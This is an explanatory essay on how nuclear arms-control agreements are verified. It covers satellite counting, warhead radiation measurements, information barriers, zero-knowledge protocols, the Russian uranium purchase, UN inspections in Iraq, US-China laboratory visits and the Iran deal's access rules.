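On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". It does not mention inspections or limits. It also gives no time frame, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

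Before the meeting, a Fox News reporter asked Trump whether he would propose inspections in all three countries. He answered, "I think it's fine", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, noted that he did not say whether he would insist on them. Afterwards, Trump told Reuters that an agreement on limits would be very hard to negotiate.

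Three-way inspections would be harder to arrange than the old two-way visits. *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) quotes Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once headed the Russian defence ministry's treaty office, in praise of New START: "transparency and predictability are much better than the gray zone". But, as with telemetry, he compared what each side would give away, and he objected to a deal in which Russia could inspect Britain's few submarines and Britain could inspect Russia's whole arsenal.

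China has far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia or the United States, so it has more to lose by disclosing where they are. It has long refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement before the summit did not repeat this condition, which may be a small opening for negotiations.

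### Counting from orbit by appointment

A few months before New START expired, Morić and Korda proposed a way to keep its limits without inspectors. The two countries would resume notifications and data exchanges, and would expose weapons at agreed times for satellites to photograph. Markings on mobile launchers and bombers would partly substitute for serial numbers. The arrangement could be a treaty or an informal promise, and other nuclear powers could join.

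The plan works best for launchers. Silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway are large, and many satellites now pass over them. The host controls what it exposes and when, and no foreigner enters the base. The host therefore has much of the control that Vaynman thinks a host needs over a monitoring instrument.

Warheads are harder to count in satellite images. The base of a re-entry vehicle is roughly half a metre across, and each pixel in images from many of the best commercial satellites covers about 30 centimetres, so a warhead would span fewer than two pixels in each direction. Government satellites capture more detail, but a country without good ones would have to trust someone else's count or ask the host to spread the covered warheads apart.

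The surprise that makes random inspections useful would also be difficult to preserve. A monitor could name a silo shortly before a satellite passed, but no inspectors would be there to watch for a crew removing warheads. Frequent satellite passes could reduce this risk, but the host would need enough notice to open the missile safely, and that might be enough time to hide a violation.

Morić and Korda suggest that the parties could instead assign a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, as START did. This would avoid exposing any warheads, but it would not fit New START's limits easily. START counted each American Trident II missile as carrying eight warheads, so 240 of them would count as 1,920, which exceeds New START's limit of 1,550 even before counting any other weapons. The parties would have to raise the limit or assign a missile fewer warheads than they knew it could carry.

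The disclosure problem remains even without inspectors. China has built more than 300 new silos, and outsiders do not know exactly how many contain missiles. If China opened the silo doors for a satellite, an enemy could learn which silos to attack. The satellite plan is more plausible for Russia and the United States, which accepted this kind of disclosure for years. It would give them better information than they have now, though less about warheads than New START did.

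The satellite plan's main difficulty with Russia may be political. Morić and Korda start from Russia's opposition to intrusive inspections, but the plan depends on notifications that Russia also stopped in 2023, even though they required no visits. Russia may have worried that Washington would pass news of bomber movements to Ukraine, or it may only have wanted to put pressure on the United States.

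## Warheads and weapon uranium: measuring a secret object

New START inspectors could not confirm that the covered objects they counted were nuclear weapons. This did little harm under a limit on deployed warheads, but under a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, a country could hand over decoys and keep the weapons. The National Academies found that no agreement had ever provided for direct verification of warheads.

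Radiation can identify the uranium and plutonium in a warhead, but the intensity and energy of the radiation that escapes depend on how much material there is and what surrounds it. A measurement good enough to prove a weapon is genuine may therefore also help a physicist work out how it is built.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

On 5 July 1989, five American scientists took a radiation detector aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava, anchored off Yalta. They were working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and had no official role. The Soviet Navy had emptied all but one of the ship's 16 launch tubes, leaving a single cruise missile with a nuclear warhead. The American and Soviet governments were then arguing over whether a treaty could limit such missiles, whose nuclear and conventional versions often look identical.

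Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. The scientists' germanium detector recorded these as peaks in a spectrum, a graph of gamma-ray counts by energy. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports 393 counts per second with the detector on the tube, above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 on the open deck. The peaks included several from uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Ordinary materials contain only minute traces of either, so the scientists could be confident that the tube held a warhead.

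The scientists also learned more than any treaty would have required. The uranium contained traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have enriched uranium recovered from reactor fuel. The plutonium was purer than typical American weapons-grade plutonium. One of the uranium-235 peaks came from gamma rays that travel, on average, only about a third of a millimetre through uranium. Since these rays reached the detector, very little heavy metal could have surrounded the uranium. The scientists also could not fit the measurements with a model in which uranium directly enclosed the plutonium.

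Many other models did fit, with plutonium masses from 3 to 6 kilograms and explosive thicknesses that varied by a factor of three, because a change in one value could offset a change in another. Fetter and colleagues concluded that measuring for less than an hour from a few positions would not reveal sensitive design information.

Cochran (2011) reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* that Russia's weapons laboratories disagreed. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California compared the spectrum with a library of American designs to find the best match. Cochran was told that they identified the general type of weapon, a two-stage design that relied on highly enriched uranium. He thought this did the Soviet Union no harm.

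The two sides of this dispute were answering different questions. The American scientists asked whether someone could work out a warhead's design from the spectrum alone. A rival's weapons laboratory already knows how to build warheads, so it can learn more from the same data. It can also keep the data and reanalyse them with better methods.

The host also failed to control how much the visitors recorded. Cochran remembers a limit of ten minutes, and Fetter remembers five in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Steve Fetter* (2026). A KGB officer watched them to enforce the limit, but they added periods for setting up and calibrating the detector and collected about 24 minutes of data. A host has good reason to want limits built into the instrument if even friendly scientists could exceed the time limit in front of a guard.

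The visit took place because Gorbachev wanted it. Cochran heard that Yuli Khariton, the director of the weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, had objected strongly and that Gorbachev had overruled him. As in the INF talks, a political leader valued the secret less than the people guarding it did.

Soviet scientists tested a method that worked from farther away on the same day. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes how a helicopter carrying neutron detectors found the warhead as it flew past. Cochran gives the range as about 70 metres and says he later learned that the Soviet Union had used the system to spy on American ships. But a layer of shielding inside the launch tube could have defeated the gamma-ray detector, and the scientists from both countries agreed that shielded warheads would be very hard to find by either method.

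The two governments eventually dealt with most naval nuclear weapons without verifying anything. In autumn 1991 Bush and Gorbachev each promised to take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, and both did over about the next two years.

### Keeping the measurement inside the box

Fetter and colleagues had suggested protecting designs with a detector that recorded only a few narrow energy bands. The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from September 1996 to September 2002, developed a more thorough solution. The United States, Russia and the IAEA wanted the agency to monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, even while the material's shape was still secret.

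Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes the options in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The parties could have limited the project to material with no secrets left, proved that each object was a particular type of warhead or component, or followed warheads from the moment they left their missiles. Instead, they chose to accept secret objects without trying to prove that the objects came from warheads. Identifying warheads would have required reference measurements that the agency could trust, and it raised much greater security concerns.

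The IAEA's involvement made secrecy a legal duty as well as a preference. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and many of the agency's inspectors come from countries that have none. If one of those inspectors had learned a warhead's dimensions, the host might have been in breach of the treaty.

The participants first looked for an instrument that could take unrestricted measurements but could not extract secrets. They found none, so they turned to an information barrier, a closed system in which sensitive detectors measure the object in full and a computer compares the results with agreed thresholds. As *The Attribute Measurement Technique* (2010) explains, only yes-or-no signals reach the display, which shows the inspector red or green lights.

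The participants agreed on three properties, or attributes, for plutonium:

- The object contains plutonium. A gamma-ray detector looks for the characteristic energies.
- The plutonium is weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. Plutonium from power reactors usually contains more plutonium-240.
- The mass exceeds an agreed minimum. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in bursts, so a neutron detector can estimate how much of it is present. The computer combines this with the isotope ratio to calculate the total.

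Suppose the minimum is 2 kilograms and the neutron detector measures 150 grams of plutonium-240. If the gamma-ray detector measures 0.07 grams of plutonium-240 per gram of plutonium-239, the object contains about 2,140 grams of plutonium-239, or roughly 2.3 kilograms of the two isotopes together. The inspector sees three green lights and learns neither the ratio nor the mass.

The host could remove 250 grams, or about 11 percent, from that object and the lights would still be green. Under the working group's unofficial benchmark, removing around 1 percent of the monitored stock was potentially important, so the lights could not reliably detect important removals on their own. The parties planned to keep the objects in sealed containers and send them to a plant that would remove the material's secret properties. The IAEA would monitor the plant's perimeter and use its ordinary methods to measure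 the plutonium that came out.

By November 2001, Russia and the United States were close to a model agreement. But the Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that the initiative was part of, and Putin's government was less interested than Yeltsin's had been. The parties declared the work a success and ended it without submitting any material.

Their final report said that the working group had found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from carrying out such a mission. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) is less positive. It notes that the parties worked out methods only for plutonium, and lists equipment authentication among the open questions. The two judgements are compatible if the equipment worked but the parties had not settled how an inspector could know that.

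### Trusting the box

The host must be sure that an information barrier doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that it doesn't show a green light for every object. Measures that reassure one side can worry the other. An inspector would like to take the device away after the measurement to examine it, but its memory might contain a warhead's spectrum. If the host keeps the device, the host could alter it before the next visit.

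Russian engineers built a system of this kind, called AVNG, at Sarov, the city once known as Arzamas-16. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, describe how they showed it to American observers over three days in June 2009. The system stood in a room shielded against radio signals, and tested for plutonium, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, and a mass above 2 kilograms. The lights were correct for every object measured:

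| Plutonium sample | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

The operators also tested a fake made from other radioactive materials that gave off neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays. They opened doors, cut the power and pressed the emergency stop, and each time the system shut itself down. The hardest test would have been a fourth plutonium sample, which weighed 2 kilograms and had a ratio of 0.10, exactly on both thresholds, but the published account of the three days includes no measurement of it.

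During the measurements, the Americans stayed in a conference room in an open area, spoke to the operators by telephone and watched a video of the measurements each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects to show on camera, such as an airline baggage tag, and asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave.

*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains how the designers tried to show that the box reported its results correctly. In open mode, a screen displayed the full results for plutonium samples with known, unclassified properties. In secure mode, only the lights worked. A cheat might program the box to give correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode, so the designers used two computers. One controlled the display and received the mode setting. The other took the measurements and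 could not receive any information from the first, including the mode setting. The observers could also choose which sample to measure next.

These precautions make cheating harder but do not rule it out. A hidden program might, for example, work out the mode by recognising a known sample from its radiation. Thron and colleagues accept that authentication will generally not produce certainty, and rely on many partial checks. The demonstration was also easier than a real inspection, because none of the plutonium was secret. To test the secure mode, an operator filled in a groove that marked the container as unclassified.

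### Norway plays a nuclear power

Britain and Norway began work on the same problem in 2007, in the first such project between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in which the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played Torland, a nuclear power dismantling its "Odin" bombs, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium, so nobody could learn anything about real weapons.

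The hosts took the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them other clothes, at least notionally, and read their notes before they left. The inspectors sealed rooms and containers, mixing glitter into the adhesive to give each seal a random pattern they could photograph and compare later. They used a jointly designed information barrier four times, and each time it confirmed that the material was present.

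Both sides reported high confidence in the result, although the exercise had exposed many weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. Covers over the dismantling tools might have hidden a container for smuggling material out. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised.

A second exercise, in December 2010, had a different outcome. This time Britain was the host, at a real Atomic Weapons Establishment site, and its team had instructions to put security first. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors did not receive plans of the building or learn how the weapon container was made. They could not judge whether their seals would work or whether the host could fool the radiation detector, and they left with an incomplete picture of what went on at the site.

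The high confidence in 2009 may therefore have come as much from a helpful host as from the equipment. Although the 2010 visit was only a first look at the site and not a full repeat, it shows that an information barrier protects only one measurement. To interpret the barrier's indicator light, the inspector also needs to know about the container, the room and the process, each of which may also be secret.

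The partners then developed a barrier for plutonium and tested it in 2012 on samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland. They wrote two versions of its software, one in a high-level programming language and one in a language much closer to machine code, to find out which was easier to check. In 2015 they still described the barrier as a research tool.

### Attributes and templates

The exercises did not resolve what Norway and the United Kingdom call the "initialization problem" of confirming at the start that the object is the declared weapon. Inspectors can use seals and cameras to track a container through a dismantling plant, but these can't show that it held a warhead to begin with.

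Attribute tests help only a little. A host could put 2.5 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in a can, pass all three tests and keep its warheads. It would have to give up that plutonium, so the tests are useful when the aim is to reduce plutonium stocks, as in the Trilateral Initiative, but much less useful for counting warheads. Adding attributes makes a fake harder to build, and one American prototype also tested whether the plutonium was symmetrical and free of oxide. But each new attribute reveals to everyone something about what warheads have in common.

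A template test compares the object with a reference warhead of the same type. The radiation from a complex object is hard to imitate, so a match is much stronger evidence than three green lights. In his CNDSI Oral History Project interview, Fetter says he always preferred templates for this reason. But the template contains a great deal of secret information, which the parties must store and protect for years. The inspectors must also be sure the reference warhead was real.

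The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* points out that an inspector could be certain a warhead is real only by opening it, which would reveal the design. A reasonable way to reduce the doubt is to let inspectors pick the reference warhead from a deployed missile, chosen at random as under New START. A country is unlikely to put decoys on its deployed missiles just to deceive inspectors.

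### A match that reveals nothing else

In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a way to compare two warheads without recording secret information. Their *Nature* article, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, borrows from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

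A machine sends high-energy neutrons through the warhead, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. Normally, the counts would form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with counts beforehand, choosing the number so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. With invented numbers and a total of 10,000, it would work like this:

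| Path of the neutrons | Loaded beforehand | Added by a real warhead | Total | Total for a fake with a lighter core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the edge | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Through the outer layers | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Through the core | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a real warhead, the totals are the same everywhere, so the picture is blank. Random variation in a count of 10,000 is typically about 100 (its square root). A total of 11,000 differs from the expected 10,000 by ten times that amount, which is too much to be chance.

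Random variation in the counts could reveal the secret. If the host loaded exactly 7,500 counts, only the 2,500 from the warhead would vary, typically by 50. The inspector could repeat the measurement and work out the 2,500 from how much the totals varied. The host therefore has to let the loaded counts vary randomly in the same way, typically by about 87 for 7,500. The total then typically varies by √(7,500 + 2,500) = 100 for every detector, whatever the warhead's design.

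The inspector also needs protection, because a host could load one set of detectors to suit a fake. The host therefore prepares two supposedly identical sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. If one set suits the real warhead and the other suits the fake, there is an even chance that the inspector will pair them in the way that hides the fraud. Otherwise, both pictures come out wrong. The host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32 over five rounds and 1 in 1,024 over ten. The same principle applied under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, where the host chose between the visitors' two sets of cable equipment.

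The detectors can be tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The tubes have no electronics that could hide a transmitter or a false program, so both sides can understand them more easily than a computer behind a barrier.

The secret stays safe only if the objects match. If the host places a genuine warhead slightly out of position, the totals will differ along its edges and reveal part of its outline. The host must also prevent the inspector from seeing the loaded detectors before use. The method still needs a genuine reference warhead, so it protects the template but does not solve the initialization problem.

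### From metal cubes to machine learning

Princeton researchers tested the idea in 2016 with patterns of steel and aluminium cubes and could detect when two patterns differed. But neutrons that pass straight through an object do not distinguish isotopes very well. A group at MIT developed another method, using gamma rays at energies that particular isotopes absorb. The rays pass through the object and then strike a foil whose composition only the host knows, so the inspector sees a signal that depends on both the object and the foil. In 2018 the group reported that this method could distinguish uranium plates from lead substitutes.

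In 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described a machine-learning method for identifying weapons-grade uranium, which the *South China Morning Post* reported that May. They simulated neutron signals from a very large number of objects, some containing weapons-grade uranium and others containing lead or less enriched uranium, and trained a program to tell the two groups apart. A plastic wall with 400 holes stands between the object and the detectors and scrambles information about the object's shape. The work matters partly because China has never opened its warheads to inspection, and exchanges between Chinese and American laboratories ended in the 1990s.

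Machine learning could make fakes harder to design, because a trained program can use combinations of signals that nobody has listed as attributes. It also makes the box harder to trust. Two governments can read a rule such as "more than 2 kilograms", but a trained program's behaviour depends on its training data. If that data came from real warheads, the inspectors could not examine it, and a dishonest host could have trained the program to accept a particular fake.

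None of these three groups has published a test on a real weapon. Simulations and experiments with cubes and plates can show that the physics works, but not whether a weapons laboratory would allow a neutron beam near a warhead containing explosives, or whether its security officers would accept a mathematical proof that no secret information leaks. In the 2010 exercise, safety rules alone limited the inspectors more than they had expected.

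### Buying the uranium instead

While scientists worked on measuring warheads, the United States bought the uranium from thousands of them. Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, proposed the idea in October 1991 and suggested it to a senior Soviet nuclear official, Viktor Mikhailov, in the hallway of a workshop in Washington. Under an agreement that ran from 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sold it as fuel for American power stations. The CNDSI Oral History Project estimates that this was enough uranium for at least 20,000 bombs.

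Russian workers cut the metal weapon parts into shavings, then turned the shavings into an oxide and the oxide into a gas. In a blending plant, the gas met a much larger flow of slightly enriched uranium in a pipe. Mixing one tonne of uranium enriched to 90 percent with 29.5 tonnes at 1.5 percent gives 30.5 tonnes of reactor fuel at about 4.4 percent.

American monitors could see the containers of shavings and hold a detector against them to check the enrichment. They read the plants' records and applied seals. At the blending point, instruments that ran between visits measured the flow and enrichment in all three pipes, so the monitors could check that the highly enriched uranium was going into the mixture. Mayhew and colleagues stress that confidence came from combining paperwork, instruments and visits rather than from any single measurement. In return, Russian monitors had the right to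 check at American plants that the fuel did not end up in weapons.

The monitors never saw a warhead, watched anyone take one apart or examined an intact weapon part. By the time they arrived, a cutting machine had destroyed the parts' shape, which was the main secret. This protected the design better than a cover or an information barrier, because the instruments had no design left to reveal. But it also prevented the monitors from proving that the uranium had come from warheads. Russia might have supplied some of it from storage and left the weapons intact.

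Washington could accept this because the agreement did not limit warheads. Uranium from a storeroom was as useful for making a bomb as uranium from a missile, and in the early 1990s it was probably easier to steal. On a visit to the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, where weeds were growing along the fence, Fetter saw small discs of highly enriched uranium that seemed to have no identifying marks, and thought he could have walked out with a handful. Every tonne that went into a reactor reduced that danger, whether or not it had come from a warhead.

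Russia earned money that it badly needed and gave away no designs. It also had little to gain from cheating, since the customer could measure the fuel on delivery, and a shipment that was short or of the wrong enrichment would have cost Russia a sale.

The United States did not learn from the purchase how many warheads Russia had dismantled or how much uranium it had kept. While deliveries were still under way, the National Academies warned that outsiders' estimates of Russia's total stocks were too uncertain to rule out a significant hidden reserve. A treaty limiting all warheads would have to resolve this uncertainty, which monitoring the blending plants could not do.

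## Iraq, China and Iran: when access served other purposes

Russia could let American monitors into its blending plants because they would see little there that could harm Russian security. Iraq had more to fear in the 1990s, when some of the UN inspectors there were working for the United States, which wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government. Iran now complains that inspections have helped its enemies too, after Israel and the United States bombed plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. China invited Americans into its nuclear test tunnels when there was no treaty to verify, and what they learned improved US intelligence.

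### What UN inspectors found in Iraq

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered the country to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and all ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest, according to an Arms Control Association chronology. Iraq had not negotiated these terms and got no right to inspect anyone else. Sanctions would continue until the Security Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

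By the UN's count, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some of them empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals. It also destroyed Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, which Iraq had presented as an animal feed factory.

Iraq had lied from the start, however. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) compares what it first declared with what it kept back:

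| | Declared | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Special warheads, for chemical or biological agents | 30 | 45 |
| Biological weapons | None | All |

In March 1992 Iraq admitted keeping some of these weapons but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. This turned out to be largely true, but it was very hard to verify. Inspectors who watch a missile being cut up can count it as destroyed, but for the missiles Iraq had blown up in private, they had to dig up fragments and compare them with old records. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war, UNSCOM never managed to verify the destruction of seven Iraqi-made missiles, and complained that Iraq's disclosures "have never been complete".

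Iraq hid its biological programme longest. In July 1995, after inspectors found that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals needed, Iraq admitted making biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. The following month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan after a family quarrel, and Iraq then admitted much more and handed over a large collection of documents. Coe and Vaynman stress that this discovery depended on a chance defection. Their point is mostly fair, although the import records had already exposed part of the programme.

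### Why Saddam feared the inspectors

By 1996 Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still turned inspectors away from certain places. Coe and Vaynman adopt the explanation of Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who studied captured Iraqi records, including recordings of Saddam's meetings. He argues that Saddam kept inspectors out of these places to protect himself.

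Iraq's Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes from inspectors and guarded Saddam. To find out whether the hiding had stopped, inspectors had to visit the office's buildings and question its staff, so they would also have learned how Saddam was protected. The presidential palaces posed the same problem, because they were big enough to conceal weapons work and Saddam lived in them. On the recordings, officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

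Saddam had good reason to worry, because the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had people in the inspection teams and, according to Coe and Vaynman, reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In June 1996 Iraqi security services broke up a CIA-backed plot by army officers. That same month, guards stopped an UNSCOM team at several military and security sites.

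UNSCOM's methods made the overlap worse. To track hidden documents, inspectors began listening to the radio traffic of the Iraqi units that moved them, some of which also protected Saddam. In December 1998, within a day of the inspectors' departure, American and British forces began four days of air strikes on targets that included barracks and offices of the same security organisations. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged to newspapers that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM. It is unclear how much of the target list came from inspections, but an Iraqi official could reasonably assume that some of it did.

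Negotiators tried managed access to sensitive sites. From June 1996, only a small group of inspectors would normally enter at first. In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors into eight presidential sites. When the teams went in that spring, they found that Iraq had removed documents and computers. The inspectors could not tell whether the missing documents concerned weapons or the president's bodyguard.

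Koblentz's evidence is unusually good because it includes what officials said to one another in private at the time. It explains where Iraq blocked inspectors better than it explains why Iraq's written declarations stayed incomplete. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) offers a reason for the incomplete declarations. Iraq's leaders expected that further admissions would make the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. They also had trouble getting subordinates to do what they wanted. Both explanations may be right, since a government can fear a coup and also have no good way out of its earlier lies.

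### How Washington read the refusals

Senior American officials treated Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own security, but the official view did not change. According to Coe and Vaynman, when the intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had been so good at hiding things that a lack of direct evidence seemed normal.

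How much a refusal reveals depends on how likely an innocent government would be to refuse too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 50 percent chance that Iraq has weapons and a 95 percent chance that it would block a palace visit if it did. If an Iraq without weapons would block the visit only 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of weapons to about 90 percent. But if an Iraq without weapons would block it 90 percent of the time, for fear of assassination, a refusal raises the chance only to about 51 percent. Officials in Washington reasoned as though the first case applied, but the recordings suggest that the second was closer to the truth.

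The CIA later accepted part of this criticism. In a 2006 review, published by the National Security Archive, it faulted its analysts for not considering how events looked to "a paranoid dictatorship". Time summarised the agency's explanation more bluntly, saying that analysts believed Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, found no sign that the intelligence agencies had distorted the evidence and concluded that they "were simply wrong".

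Coe and Vaynman argue that, without the danger to his regime, Saddam would have had no reason to refuse any inspection, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The last round of inspections makes this doubtful. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 with stronger powers, entered a presidential palace within days of starting work and carried out more than 700 inspections. They found no stockpiles, and the United States invaded anyway. Iraq's cooperation was late and incomplete, so the inspectors could not rule out hidden weapons. But the United States had made Saddam's removal its official policy in 1998, so Iraq could expect little reward for complying. Even in Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needs a reward as well as a safe level of access.

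### Americans in China's test tunnels

The American visits to China's nuclear weapons sites were not inspections, since China had not agreed to limit anything there. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, credits most of them to Yang Fujia, a Chinese physicist close to the founders of the country's bomb programme. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the later exchanges, so he knows the subject well but has a stake in how people judge it.

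In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, to visit the Lop Nur test site as a private citizen. Agnew walked through the tunnels, watched the drilling and took home pieces of rock, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse. Five more Americans visited in June 1990. Three of them worked in foreign intelligence analysis. Their hosts knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists.

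Pan, a nuclear policy researcher, writes that information about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped the United States to estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. The connection is a matter of seismology. Analysts often use a formula of this form:

m = c + 0.75 × log₁₀(W)

Here m is the magnitude of the seismic signal and W is the yield in kilotons. The constant c depends on the local rock and on how much of the explosion's energy turns into seismic waves. With typical values, an explosion of magnitude 5.5 has a yield of about 74 kilotons if c is 4.1, but only about 29 kilotons if c is 4.4. Rock samples and depths help analysts choose the right value of c. Agnew simply asked his hosts for rock samples, while the United States and the Soviet Union wrote long procedures for collecting this kind of information from each other's tests.

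China did not get equal access. Agnew brought back a Chinese request for help with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, but the US Department of Energy refused, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 1994 a Chinese delegation toured the three American weapons laboratories. It also asked to see the Nevada Test Site, in return for the 1990 visit to Lop Nur, but the department refused.

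That October, Hecker and four colleagues visited China's main weapons laboratory at Mianyang. By his account, they learned more about the Chinese weapons establishment than the United States had ever been shown. China exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week, but Hecker, a guest of the laboratory responsible, did not know about it at the time.

The official exchange programme, which the US government authorised in July 1994, was more cautious. Officials from six government bodies supervised it and at first limited it to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating equipment to guard and account for nuclear material. China learned methods it badly needed, since Hecker had found lax or non-existent safety and security practices at a civilian institute in 1994. The United States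 got some assurance that Chinese nuclear material would not be stolen, along with contacts in a very secretive establishment.

China's reasons for opening its weapons sites are less clear. Hecker thinks its scientists mainly wanted to learn from foreign colleagues, which government policy encouraged at the time. A nuclear power may also benefit from letting a rival see that its weapons work, though Hecker does not mention this as a motive.

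### The espionage scandal

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead for American submarine-launched missiles. A congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox later concluded that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors had Lee held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

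The laboratory exchanges stopped, although a panel of experts led by Admiral David Jeremiah had advised the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts rather than abandon them. The panel found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up some of its work. It also found that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads.

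The joint projects can't have been the source of the W88 information, because they began two years after the informant appeared. Earlier visits could have been, but Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

From 2003, officials on both sides tried to revive the exchanges. A senior Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency could get agreement in Washington on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The two countries kept working together on civilian nuclear security, but the weapons laboratories mostly stayed out of it.

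### The access rules of the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, both for 15 years. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz every day for 15 years, monitor the manufacture of centrifuge parts for 20 years, and follow uranium from the mines for 25 years. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, the wider inspection rules that many other countries had accepted.

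The hardest bargaining concerned places that Iran had not declared, including military bases. The agreement set a timetable for them:

1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned about a place and asks for an explanation.
2. If the answer isn't good enough, the agency may request access, giving its reasons. It may not use a request to interfere with Iran's military activities.
3. Iran may propose another way to settle the question. The two sides have 14 days from the request to agree.
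4. If they fail, a commission of the eight parties has seven days to advise on a solution. Five votes are enough.
5. Iran has three more days to carry it out.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a request for access. But the process could take 24 days. Iran would have struggled to remove every trace of uranium from a building in that time, because the particles are tiny and get into cracks and drains. If no uranium had been involved, it could much more easily have removed computers or equipment for testing explosives.

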